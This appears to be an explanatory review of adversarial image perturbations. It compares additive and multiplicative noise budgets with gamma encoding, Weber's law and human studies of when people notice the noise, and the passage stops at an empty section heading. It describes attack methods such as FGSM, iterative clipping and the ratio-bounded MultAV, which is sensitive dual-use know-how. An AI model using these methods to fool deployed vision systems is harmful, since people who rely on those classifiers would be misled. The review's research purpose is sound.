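# Brightness-dependent limits on adversarial noise and the human visual threshold

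## Adversarial noise, pixel values and the visual threshold

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For images, it is usually faint noise over the whole picture. A person may notice nothing different about the altered copy, while an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the copy a different label. Researchers use such noise to test how fragile vision models are, and some use it protectively, for instance to keep facial recognition systems from identifying people in photographs. In both uses the noise has to stay small, and the usual limit is a single number that applies to every pixel. For example, a pixel in a night sky and a pixel in a snowfield may each change by up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

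The smallest change a person can notice depends on the brightness of the spot, the texture around it and the light in the room. Some attacks therefore vary their limit on the noise with brightness, in the hope that people will notice the noise less at the same strength. Whether this should work depends on how much a step in pixel value changes the light from a screen, and on how the eye's threshold varies with that light.

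### The perturbation and its budget

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, write the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation. The attacker searches for the δ that drives the model's output as far as possible from its output on x, under the condition

‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which gives a single size to a long list of changes, and ε (epsilon) is the budget. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which proposes an attack built on properties of the human eye, gives the three usual norms. The l-0 norm counts the pixels that change. The l-2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change in the image. With the l-infinity norm, ε is an additive budget, the largest change allowed to any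 pixel value.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If every value changes by 8, the l-infinity norm is 8 and the l-2 norm is about 3,100. An attacker limited to the same l-2 norm could instead change about 960 values by 100 each and leave the rest alone, which would look very different. Neither norm depends on the brightness of the original pixels, so the same perturbation δ has the same size in a dark photograph as in a bright one.

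The simplest attack under an additive budget is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label y, and ∇J lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. If the gradient at three pixel values is 0.9, −0.002 and 0.04, and ε is 4, the attack changes them by +4, −4 and +4. Each value moves by the whole budget, including the one that hardly affects the model. Guo and colleagues apply the method to VGG-19, an image classifier, with ε = 4/255, which is four steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The model had recognised a robin with 98.23% confidence, but it misclassified the picture after the step.

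Stronger attacks repeat the step at a smaller size and, after each round, clip any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Some also drop the sign function and use the magnitude of the gradient, so pixels change by different amounts. These differences depend on the model's sensitivity, not the viewer's, and the limit of ε is still the same for every pixel except near the ends of the scale, where a pixel at 3, for example, can fall by no more than 3.

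A larger ε generally raises the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs as the attacker intended), but it also makes the noise easier to see. A limit that matched the eye's sensitivity more closely could ease this trade-off by moving the noise to places where viewers tolerate more of it.

### Code values, luminance and gamma encoding

The budget is measured in code values, the numbers from 0 to 255 stored in each channel of an ordinary 8-bit image. But the eye receives light, so the relevant quantity for vision is luminance, the light that a screen emits or a surface reflects, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength.

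Code values are not proportional to luminance. Poynton (1998), a video engineer, traces this in *GammaFAQ* to the cathode-ray tube, whose light output rises roughly as the 2.5 power of the applied voltage. Cameras and image files compensate with gamma encoding, which converts luminance into code values using approximately the inverse curve. This gives dark tones more of the available codes than a proportional encoding would.

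The curve also remained in use after the cathode-ray tube because it resembles the eye's response to light, a match that Poynton calls "an amazing coincidence". To the eye, a source with 18% of the luminance of a reference looks about half as bright. To show the benefit, Poynton considers a range of luminance from 1 to 100 and assumes that viewers can tell two patches apart when their luminances differ by about 1%. A file that stored luminance directly would need steps of 0.01 at the dark end to avoid visible bands, and the same steps all the way to white, which takes about 9,900 codes. If each code instead stands for a luminance 1% above the last, about 460 codes suffice. With only 256 linear codes, neighbouring dark tones differ by far more than 1% and smooth shadows break into bands.

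Most images on the web use the sRGB gamma curve. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft proposed it in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996), and it later became an international standard. The proposal gives the example of a mid-level grey, which would have code 46 if codes were proportional to light but falls near the middle of the scale in sRGB. An additive budget on sRGB codes therefore limits something closer to perceived lightness than to physical light, though how close depends on how well the encoding matches the eye's behaviour.

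### Weber's law and where it fails

Vision researchers measure the eye's threshold by showing an observer a uniform background of luminance L, superimposing a spot, and raising the spot's luminance until the observer detects it. The spot's extra luminance at that point, ΔL, is the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate, such as 75% correct in a two-choice test.

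Ernst Heinrich Weber noticed in 1834 that thresholds of this kind grow in proportion to what is already there. RIT's *Weber's Law*, a teaching page, explains it with weights and invented figures: if a person holding 2 kg needs another 0.2 kg to feel a difference, the same person holding 5 kg needs another 0.5 kg. For light the law reads

ΔL / L = k,

with k a constant, the Weber fraction. Webvision's *Light and Dark Adaptation*, a chapter of an online textbook on the retina, puts k at 0.02 to 0.03 for the cones, the receptors of daylight vision, and at 0.14 for the rods, which take over in dim light. On a background of 50 candelas per square metre (cd/m², the unit of luminance) the cones would thus need an increment of 1 to 1.5. On a background of 5 they would need a tenth of that.

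Gustav Fechner turned this rule about thresholds into a claim about sensation. He assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount to what a person feels. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation in two lines. If a small change ΔI in a stimulus of intensity I produces a change in sensation

ΔS = k · ΔI / I

(k here is a scaling constant, no longer the Weber fraction), then summing over many small steps gives

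S = k · ln I + C.

Under Fechner's law, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so doubling the luminance adds k · ln 2 to the sensation at any starting level. If the law is taken at face value, the natural limit on adversarial noise seems to be a limit on the factor by which a pixel may change, or equivalently an additive limit on the pixel's logarithm.

Fechner's assumption goes beyond the data, because the thresholds fix the ratio ΔL / L but not how sensations add up. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* describes how Wilhelm Wundt interpreted the same law as one about judgement, or how people compare two sensations. This dispute matters little for adversarial noise, because a limit meant to keep noise unnoticed needs only the threshold. The conditions under which the threshold departs from Weber's law matter much more.

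One departure from Weber's law occurs in dim light. According to Webvision, the rods' threshold stays flat at first as the background brightens from darkness, because random activity inside the retina swamps anything the faint background contributes. The threshold then rises roughly as the square root of the background, because light arrives in discrete quanta whose number fluctuates by about the square root of its average, and a spot has to stand out from these fluctuations to be detected. At higher levels the threshold comes closer to being proportional to the background, but the rods' slope on logarithmic axes is still 0.8 or less, where Weber's law requires 1. At the top of their range the rods saturate and the threshold rises steeply. *Light adaptation controls visual sensitivity by adjusting the speed and gain* also describes proportional thresholds at high light levels and square-root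 thresholds at low ones. Fechner himself proposed a correction for dim light, ΔI = k · I + constant, in which the constant dominates when the background is very dim.

The threshold also depends on the target's size and duration. According to Webvision, H. B. Barlow found in the 1950s that thresholds for small, brief spots follow the square root of the background's brightness over the entire range of daylight vision, while thresholds for large, long-lasting spots nearly follow Weber's law. Reeves, Grayhem and Hwang (2018), in *Rapid Adaptation of Night Vision*, found the same difference for rods. Three observers reported whether they saw a 200-millisecond flash on a steady dim field. The threshold followed the square-root law when the flash covered 0.08 degrees of the visual field and Weber's law when it covered 1.3 degrees.

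Adversarial noise falls between these cases. A screen pixel a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 centimetres, covers about 0.024 degrees, well under the size of the smaller flash, which favours the square-root law. However, the noise in a still picture does not flash, and *The time–intensity uncertainty principle in vision* confirms that sensitivity to luminance contrast improves with longer exposure. Neighbouring pixels whose values happen to shift in the same direction may also merge into larger blotches. The classic experiments do not settle which law applies to such noise.

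A viewer's eye does not adapt to each pixel separately. Palma-Amestoy, Provenzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Perceptually Inspired Variational Framework for Color Enhancement* that the eye can adapt to light levels across a range of about ten billion to one, but never to the whole range at once; it adjusts to the average of the scene in view. They accept that Weber's law is imperfect but consider it good over a range comparable to that of most imaging systems. This is a reasonable defence of the law as an approximation for pictures, though the approximation is weakest in deep shadow inside an otherwise bright image, where the eye has adapted to much brighter light.

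In work on image noise, luminance adaptation means that the just-noticeable difference (JND) depends on the brightness of the background. Weber's law is the simplest description of this dependence, but thresholds measured on actual screens follow a more complicated curve.

Contrast masking is the reduced visibility of a change that lies on texture or edges. Liu and colleagues demonstrate it by altering a three-by-three block of pixels by 100 code values, once in a smooth area and once in a textured area of the same picture. The block is easy to spot in the smooth area and hard to find in the textured one. Legge (1981), in *A power law for contrast discrimination*, measured the effect with striped patterns. The extra contrast observers needed to see a difference grew as a power of the contrast already present, with an exponent of about 0.6 for coarse stripes and 0.7 for finer ones. Doubling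 the background contrast therefore raises the threshold by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, less than the factor of 2 that a Weber-type law would give. Masking is separate from brightness, since a dark region can be smooth or textured.

### Eight code values at three brightnesses

The effect of an additive budget on luminance is easy to compute. Take three grey pixels with code values 20, 128 and 230, and add 8 to each. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the conversion for sRGB. Divide the code by 255 to get a number s between 0 and 1. If s is at most 0.04045, which covers codes 0 to 10, the linear value is s / 12.92. Otherwise it is

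((s + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

The relative luminance of a colour is 0.2126 times the linear red value plus 0.7152 times the green plus 0.0722 times the blue, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For a grey, the three values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so the formula for one channel gives the luminance.

For the dark pixel, the change raises s from 0.0784 to 0.1098 and the luminance from 0.0070 to 0.0116. The table gives the results for all three pixels, and the step that remains when stray light from the room falls on the screen.

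| Code value | Relative luminance | Step, no stray light | Step, stray light 1% of white | Step, stray light 5% of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 28 | 0.0070 → 0.0116 | 66% | 27% | 8% |
| 128 → 136 | 0.216 → 0.246 | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| 230 → 238 | 0.791 → 0.855 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

On an ideal screen in a dark room, adding the same eight code values therefore produces a relative change in light about eight times as large in the dark region as in the bright one. The bright pixel gains nearly fourteen times as much light in absolute terms, but by Weber's law only the relative change determines whether the change is visible. With a Weber fraction of 0.02 to 0.03, the dark step is more than 20 times the threshold and the bright step is 3 or 4 times the threshold. These multiples apply to large patches, and an isolated pixel would need a much bigger step to be visible.

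Without gamma encoding, the imbalance would be much worse. If the file stored luminance directly, the same three greys would have code values of about 2, 55 and 202, and adding 8 would change their luminance by roughly 450%, 15% and 4%. The ratio between the dark and bright steps would be about 113 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. A uniform limit on changes to ordinary sRGB values therefore already partly matches the eye's sensitivity, and a brightness-dependent limit only has to correct the remaining imbalance.

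Room light reflected from the screen's glass adds the same amount to every pixel, so it shrinks the relative step far more for a dark pixel than for a bright one. Stokes and colleagues set this viewing flare at 1% for their reference conditions and at 5% for a typical office or home. At 5%, the dark pixel's step falls from 66% to 8%, level with the bright pixel's, and the largest relative change is now at middle grey. Even in a dark room, a screen emits some light at code 0. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* registry entry lists a white of 80 cd/m² and a black of 0.2 cd/m². If that black level adds to every pixel, the dark pixel's step drops to about 49%.

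The imbalance also depends on which threshold law applies. On the reference screen, the dark pixel emits about 0.6 cd/m², a level where both rods and cones are active and Weber's law begins to fail. Under the square-root law, the relevant ratio is ΔL/√L, which is 0.055, 0.065 and 0.072 for the three pixels, so the imbalance slightly reverses. Other code values would give a similar result because luminance rises as roughly the 2.2 power of the code value, which makes the luminance change from a fixed code step grow at nearly the same rate as the square root of luminance.

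The standard lightness scale of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), based on the cube root of luminance, falls in between. Poynton gives its formula and notes that a difference of one unit is roughly the smallest visible. On this scale the three steps measure 3.9, 3.1 and 2.8 units, so the dark pixel still changes most, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than 8.

The case for giving dark pixels a smaller noise budget is therefore strong if Weber's law holds for pixel noise in a dark room, modest on the CIE scale, and absent under the square-root law. Only measurements of what people notice can show which of these applies.

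### Noticed by a person, flagged by software

Papers on attacks often call a perturbation "undetectable" without specifying the detector, which could be a person who looks at the image or a program that examines the file for manipulation. A program reads code values directly, so the screen, the room and the eye's threshold do not limit it, and it may detect a regular pattern of single code steps in a shadow that no viewer can see. But a viewer may see grain that a program classifies as ordinary camera noise. Weber's law and the thresholds above apply only to human viewers. A limit that hides noise from viewers could make it easier for software to find, for instance if it concentrated the changes in one range of brightness.

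Researchers can test whether people notice adversarial noise by asking them to tell original images from attacked ones, and Guo and colleagues mention studies that do this. Such tests are slow, and most papers instead report an image-quality metric, a formula or network that scores how much two images differ. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible signal with the average squared change, in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares luminance, contrast and structure on a scale from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images in the internal features of a neural network, and a lower value means a closer match.

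Guo and colleagues judge LPIPS to be closer to human perception than the traditional metrics, but caution that computed scores do not always agree with what people see. For example, noise of exactly eight code values at every pixel gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels on any image, so an evenly dark picture and an evenly bright one get the same score, although the relative change in luminance may differ between them by a factor of eight.

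## Fixed-size additive noise: at what size people see it

Most attacks on image models keep the noise they add within a budget, usually 8/255, or eight code values. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, call this the typical budget. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, describe it as the established standard for imperceptible attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs. Both papers treat the number as a convention and don't derive it from the eye's threshold.

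An early estimate put the limit of visibility higher. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, looked through a few hundred attacked photographs themselves and judged when the noise became visible. For the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the full budget, they estimated a limit of about 15 code values. An older attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network and concentrates it on the main object. Its largest single change could reach about 100 before the noise was slightly visible in almost all images, although the average change was again about 15. The l-infinity norm was therefore a poor guide to visibility when the noise was uneven. Luo and colleagues call their figures a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network.

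### Judging one photograph at a time

Redgrave and Czajka ran a much larger test. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and asked them whether each photograph, shown on its own, was perturbed. The photographs showed birds, at 224 by 224 pixels, from a pool of 1,000 that covered 200 species equally. Participants first saw a clean photograph and one attacked at 8/255, to show them what the noise looked like, and then a clean photograph and one attacked at 1/255, to warn them that the task could be hard. Each person then judged 50 images, which were ten photographs in five versions, one clean and the others with noise budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The survey had two editions, one with noise computed against ResNet50 and the other against DenseNet121, both common image classifiers.

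Participants were poor at spotting noise of size 1/255 and 2/255, and Redgrave and Czajka write that people almost always missed the smallest changes. Participants spotted the noise in most cases at 4/255 and in more than 80% of cases at 8/255.

The paper plots the answers for clean photographs beside the others, but its discussion doesn't give the false-alarm rate, the share of clean photographs that people called perturbed. Without it, the detection rates are hard to interpret. Four in five images carried noise, and a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have had a perfect detection rate at every level. Suppose people detected 80% of the images at 8/255. On an even mix of those and clean images, they would be right 85% of the time if they raised false alarms on 10% of the clean ones, but only 65% of the time if they did so on half. The rise in detection from level to level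 is firmer evidence, because a general tendency to answer "perturbed" would raise all four rates together.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images attacked at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks, and that smaller budgets are more dangerous. Their classifier measurements support the second point. An undefended ResNet50 recognised 73.7% of clean bird photographs but only 0.15% of those attacked at 1/255, so an attacker does not need visible noise to fool it. Larger budgets matter against models trained on attacked images. A ResNet50 with the standard form of this training recognised 34.6% of clean photographs and still recognised 27.8% at 1/255, falling to 4.6% only at 8/255.

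The authors also suggest that untrained staff could identify the cause of most failures at 8/255. That goes beyond the experiment, in which people had just seen examples and knew to look for noise. Attacked images would presumably be rare in ordinary use. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, and staff caught 80% of these but also flagged 10% of clean images, more than 99% of the images they flagged would be clean.

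In other tests, people detected noise at 8/255 far less often. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, includes a test with 50 single images, half of them clean. Participants flagged 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also misjudged more clean images at 8/255 than at 16/255, which suggests a good deal of guessing. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which adds noise to pictures so that image generators cannot learn from them, viewers were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The authors interpret this as discrimination near the threshold, with some viewers seeing the noise and others not.

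Several differences could explain the gap between 27.4% and more than 80%. Participants in the bird survey saw every photograph five times, so they could compare versions from memory, and most of the images carried noise. The choice of attack also matters, since detection in the 2026 work ranged from about 30% to 84% across four attacks with the same budget of 16/255. An additive budget limits how much any pixel can change, but not how many pixels reach that limit or what pattern they form.

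### A change too small for the same scale

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) computed perturbations that targeted neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that contributes to object recognition. The neurons responded to perturbations with an l-2 size of only 1, and the researchers wanted to know whether people could see changes that small.

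Fifty people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed two images for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of plain grey, and the participant then had up to ten seconds to report whether they were completely identical. Each attacked image and its clean original were shown in four pairings: clean then attacked, attacked then clean, attacked twice, and clean twice. The correct answer was therefore "identical" in half of these trials. Guessing would score 50%, and participants scored 51% when the noise had an l-2 size of 1. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because every tenth trial showed two different photographs and participants got 97.4% of these right.

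Comparing this 51% with the 80% from the bird survey does not reveal a threshold between them. Guo, Lee and colleagues limit the l-2 norm, with black counted as 0 and white as 1, so changing one pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73. They equate an l-infinity budget of 32/255 with an l-2 size of 48.7, which is correct for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels if every value changes by the full budget. The same calculation gives the other sizes in the table.

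| Noise, if spread evenly | Values per image | Change per value, in code values | l-2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-site test | 150,528 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Bird survey at 1/255 | 150,528 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bird survey at 8/255 | 150,528 | 8 | 12.2 |
| Printed ballot mark, l-infinity limit | 2,000 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Printed ballot mark, l-2 limit | 2,000 | 11.4 | 2 |

The neural-site noise was thus smaller than the smallest noise in the bird survey would be if it used its full budget. On an 8-bit screen, it would amount to changing about 43% of the values by one step and leaving the rest unchanged. This conversion fails when the noise is uneven. An attack with an l-2 size of 1 could instead change about 1,000 values by eight steps each and leave more than 99% of the image unchanged. That noise would have the same l-infinity norm as the most visible noise in the bird photographs and the same l-2 norm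 as the noise in the images that nobody could tell apart.

Guo, Lee and colleagues describe the noise in earlier primate experiments, with l-2 sizes between 21.4 and 43, as clearly visible to people. Spread evenly over an image of the same format, these sizes come to about 14 to 28 code values, which agrees fairly well with the 2015 estimate.

### Sixteen code values on a printed ballot

Kamal and colleagues studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. In their scenario, an attacker compromises the ballot printer and adds noise to blank bubbles so the classifier counts them as filled. The noise must not make a voter think someone has already marked the ballot or tampered with it.

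To set the limits, six US election-security experts looked at physical examples and chose an imperceptible level for each type of attack by majority vote. The images were greyscale and only 40 by 50 pixels. For the l-infinity attack, the panel chose 16/255 from six candidates between 4/255 and 255/255. For the l-2 attack it chose a size of 2, and for an attack limited to 20 pixels it accepted changes of up to 64/255. These limits transfer poorly to other images. As the table shows, an l-2 size of 2 allows an average change of about 11 code values on a ballot mark but only 1.3 on one of the bird photographs.

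The panel's limit of 16/255 is compatible with the 80% detection rate at 8/255. The six specialists judged how much noise was acceptable, and nobody tested whether they could tell attacked marks from clean ones. Specks and uneven grey are also ordinary on a printed form, so a voter has no reason to take them for an attack. The panel's choice is reasonable as a working limit for ballots, but it provides little evidence about what people notice in photographs on a screen.

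### Medium, viewing time and a reference image

Printing affects how well noise fools the model as well as how visible it is to people. At 16/255, two of the four classifiers that Kamal and colleagues trained on realistic marks misread every digital attacked image. After the images were printed, scanned and cleaned with a denoising network, both read every image correctly, while the other two still misread more than 40%. A medium that hides noise from people may therefore also remove the part that fools the model, so setting a visibility limit for print requires testing the attack in print.

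Screens also varied, because the participants on Prolific and Mechanical Turk used their own. Guo, Lee and colleagues could only estimate the size of the image in the visual field from typical monitors and viewing distances. Nobody measured the luminance of the displays or the light in the rooms, so the changes in light that reached the participants' eyes are unknown, even though the code values are exact.

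Viewers are more sensitive to noise when they see an image for longer. A person looking at a still picture can also search it, lean closer and return to a suspicious patch, which is not possible in a tenth of a second. The bird survey and the neural-site test used different exposure times, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show how much the threshold depends on exposure time. Measuring this would require showing the same attacked images for several durations.

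Noise should be easier to find when viewers have a clean original for comparison, because they no longer have to decide whether a speckle belongs to the scene. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which attacks systems that locate people's limbs in photographs, had participants look at the original and the attacked image as a pair and rate the difference. The mean rating stayed below 2 for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 code values and rose above 2.5 for 16 and 32. Many people could have seen the noise even where the average was low, because the scale had one category for differences that were perceptible without being annoying and another for annoying ones. The ratings therefore can't be compared directly with the bird survey, although they look more lenient despite the reference image.

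The right test arrangement depends on the viewer. Someone who sees a manipulated picture online normally has no original to compare it with, so single images are a fair test of that situation. A photographer who adds protective noise to a portrait knows the original well and will notice smaller changes.

### Reporting distortion without claiming invisibility

Some recent authors no longer treat a small budget as proof that noise is invisible. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 216,000 attacked images for testing software that recognises AI-generated pictures. They used budgets of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255 and measured how much the attacked images differed from the clean ones. Their abstract still mentions imperceptible perturbations as a tool of malicious actors, but they write of their own images that "we do not describe the RAID perturbations as imperceptible".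 Distortion was lowest at 8/255, and they treat the noise at 16/255 and 32/255 as a bounded worst case with clearly measurable changes to image structure.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. Their attack shifts a model's confidence in its answer to a question about a picture without changing the answer. They describe the noise as small, concede that it is visible on close inspection in a minority of the images, and "make no claim of invisibility". They also scored two harmless edits for comparison.

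| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS (lower is closer) | Mean SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Light JPEG compression (quality 95) | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

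The harmless edits help interpret the noise's scores, but they also show a weakness in the metrics. The noise and the two-pixel crop score nearly the same on LPIPS, and the crop scores far worse on SSIM, yet a person who sees only the cropped picture would see nothing wrong with it. Both metrics measure the difference between two images, and a slight shift of every edge can make that difference large without causing a visible flaw.

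The scores also vary widely from image to image at the same budget. In RAID, the standard deviation of LPIPS at 8/255 is 0.07, almost as large as the mean of 0.09. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a maximum of 0.385 at 8/255, close to RAID's average at 32/255. The image content and the attack evidently determine much of the distortion that a fixed epsilon produces. Reporting the scores is better than only claiming that the noise is invisible, but it does not replace a test with viewers.

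### The case for a uniform budget

A uniform budget is easy to enforce by clipping and easy to check, and neither step depends on human vision. Khanmohammadi and colleagues verified from the stored 8-bit files that all 120,000 of their attacked images stayed within 8/255. A limit in units of visibility would require assumptions about the screen, the viewing distance and the room, and laboratories could reasonably disagree about all of them.

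It also makes results comparable. Redgrave and Czajka could compare their training method with several others because all the models faced the same four budgets. If every group used its own model of the eye, a lower attack success rate could mean either that the classifier was more robust or that the limit was stricter. But noise with the same epsilon does not look the same to viewers in every image, as the ballot and bird examples show.

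Certified defences are another reason. Such a defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated set can change the model's output, and the set is usually defined by a norm limit such as |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. If an attacker instead has a separate limit bᵢ for each value, the proof still applies as long as no bᵢ exceeds ε, because every permitted perturbation also satisfies the uniform limit. But a certificate for 8 code values does not cover an attacker who may change shadows by 4 and highlights by 12, even if the average limit is below 8. The defender then needs either a certificate for 12, which is stronger and harder to obtain, or a new proof for limits that vary with the image.

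These are good reasons to keep using the uniform budget to measure how robust a model is, but they don't support the claim that noise within the budget is invisible.

### No separate results for dark and bright regions

None of these results shows whether people notice the noise sooner in dark regions, where the same eight code values make a larger relative change in light. Redgrave and Czajka group their detection rates by budget, and Guo, Lee and colleagues average theirs by l-2 size. The election panel chose a single l-infinity limit, even though blank bubbles are mostly white and filled ones mostly dark. The SSIM and LPIPS scores are averages over whole images.

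Guo, Lee and colleagues estimated a detection rate for each attacked image, so their data could be re-sorted to compare darker and brighter photographs. But a dark photograph can contain bright areas, and it may also differ in texture, which hides noise. A cleaner experiment would confine the noise to the dark or the bright parts of the same picture. In 2015, Luo and colleagues multiplied the perturbation by a mask to restrict it to the main object or the background, and measured how this affected the networks' accuracy. A mask based on brightness could be used to test whether people detect noise more easily in the dark or the bright parts.

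## Multiplicative and log-domain noise: the ratio bound in video attacks

A simple way to tie the limit on adversarial noise to brightness is to multiply each pixel by a factor near 1 instead of adding a number to it. The same factor then changes a bright pixel by more code values than a dark one. In *MultAV*, Lo and Patel (2021) built such an attack against networks that recognise human actions in video.

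The idea for the attack came from speckle, the grainy noise in radar and ultrasound images, which multiplies the signal instead of adding to it. Another motive was to find out whether defences trained on additive noise would cope with a different kind. Although the attack was not designed around the eye, it limits the relative change at every pixel, which is also what Weber's law suggests for noise that people should not notice.

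### The update rule and the ratio bound

MultAV repeats small steps, like the stronger additive attacks, but multiplies or divides each pixel value by a step factor α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ · α^sign(∇J)).

The exponent is +1 where a higher value would raise the loss J and −1 where a lower one would. The clip then pulls back any value that has broken the ratio bound

max(x′/x, x/x′) ≤ r,

where x is the original value and x′ the altered one. With r = 1.04, a value can rise to 1.04 times the original or fall to 1/1.04 of it, about 96.2%. Lo and Patel prefer this to an additive limit because an additive limit would cut off more of a multiplicative change in bright pixels than in dark ones.

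The ratio bound requires both log(x′/x) and log(x/x′) to be at most log r. Since the second is the negative of the first, the two conditions combine into

|log x′ − log x| ≤ log r.

A ratio bound of r on a pixel is therefore an additive bound of log r on its logarithm, or 0.039 for r = 1.04. Multiplying x by α adds log α to log x, so the update becomes an addition. The direction of each step stays the same, because the gradient with respect to log x is x times the gradient with respect to x, and x is positive. This version of MultAV is thus the ordinary sign-based attack applied to the logarithm of the video.

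It can also be written as additive noise whose size depends on the pixel. At the upper limit,

x′ = x + x(r − 1),

and at the lower limit x′ = x − x(1 − 1/r). Lo and Patel rewrite their update in the same way and call the result a signal-dependent additive perturbation. In their magnified map of the noise, the outlines of objects are visible, because bright and dark surfaces receive different amounts.

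They also define an l-2 version, in which the exponent is the gradient divided by its l-2 norm. Its constraint, that the l-2 norm of x′/x be at most 161 in the experiments, can't be right as printed. An unchanged video has a ratio of 1 at every value, and in a single colour frame of 100 by 100 pixels those ratios already have an l-2 norm of 173. The calculations below use the sign-based version, which doesn't have this problem.

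### From code values to luminance

Weber's law concerns luminance, while MultAV multiplies code values. If luminance follows a power law, L = c · x^γ, then

L′/L = (x′/x)^γ, or log L = γ · log x + log c.

The power law only stretches the logarithmic scale by a factor of γ and shifts it, so a ratio bound of r on code values is a ratio bound of r^γ on luminance. With γ = 2.2, a bound of 1.04 on code values becomes 1.09 on luminance, a change of up to 9%.

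The sRGB curve only approximates a power law, and the offset in its formula lowers the effective exponent for dark pixels. The exponent is 1 on the linear stretch up to code 10, about 1.4 at code 20, 2.2 at code 128 and 2.3 at code 230. The table gives the exact results for greys on an ideal screen without stray light, alongside the results of an additive change of four codes, the budget Lo and Patel use for comparison.

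| Code value | Range at r = 1.04 | Luminance change at the two limits | Luminance change from adding 4 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.2 to 20.8 | −5.3%, +5.7% | +31% |
| 128 | 123.1 to 133.1 | −8.1%, +8.9% | +6.9% |
| 230 | 221.2 to 239.2 | −8.5%, +9.3% | +4.0% |

Under the additive budget, the dark pixel again has by far the largest relative change in light. With the ratio bound, the relative change is 1.6 times as large in the bright pixel as in the dark one. If Weber's law held for pixel noise, the ratio bound would make the noise about equally visible at all three brightnesses. The noise would still be visible, since a 9% change is three to five times the Weber fraction of the cones. The ratio bound r would have to be about 1.01 to bring a large patch down to the threshold.

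On the CIE lightness scale, however, the additive budget is more even than the ratio bound. From dark to bright, adding four codes gives steps of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4 units, while the upward steps under the ratio bound are 0.4, 2.0 and 3.2. The ratio bound is less even because it shrinks dark changes that gamma encoding has already reduced. Room light increases this unevenness. If stray light adds 5% of white to every pixel, the ratio-bounded change falls to 0.7% in the dark pixel but stays at 8.7% in the bright one. In an ordinary room, ratio-bounded noise would be well hidden in shadows and would show first in highlights.

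### Rounding, unequal steps and black pixels

The maximum upward step is slightly larger than the maximum downward step. At code 128, the value can rise by 5.12 or fall by 4.92. The gap widens as r increases, and at r = 1.25 a pixel can gain 25% or lose 20%.

An 8-bit file stores only whole codes, which affects dark pixels most. With r = 1.04, the limits at code 20 are 19.2 and 20.8. These round to 19 and 21, which both break the bound because 20/19 and 21/20 are at least 1.05. If the attacker keeps strictly to the bound, a pixel at 128 can take values from 124 to 133, and one at 230 can take values from 222 to 239, but no pixel from 1 to 24 can change at all. Rounding to the nearest code is more lenient, but still leaves codes up to 12 unchanged. Lo and Patel do not discuss rounding, which matters little for their mid-tones but determines whether dark pixels can have any noise.

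A black pixel stays black under either rule, because zero times any factor is zero. Since MultAV treats the colour channels separately, any single channel at zero also stays at zero. A pure red with codes 200, 0 and 0 can become a lighter or darker red, but it can't gain any green or blue. Codes from 246 upward can't rise by the full allowed amount because the scale stops at 255.

All of this assumes a scale on which black is 0. Many networks subtract an average from the pixel values before processing them. Multiplying after that subtraction would push values away from the average instead of away from black, so the noise would be weakest in the mid-tones.

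### The attack on video networks

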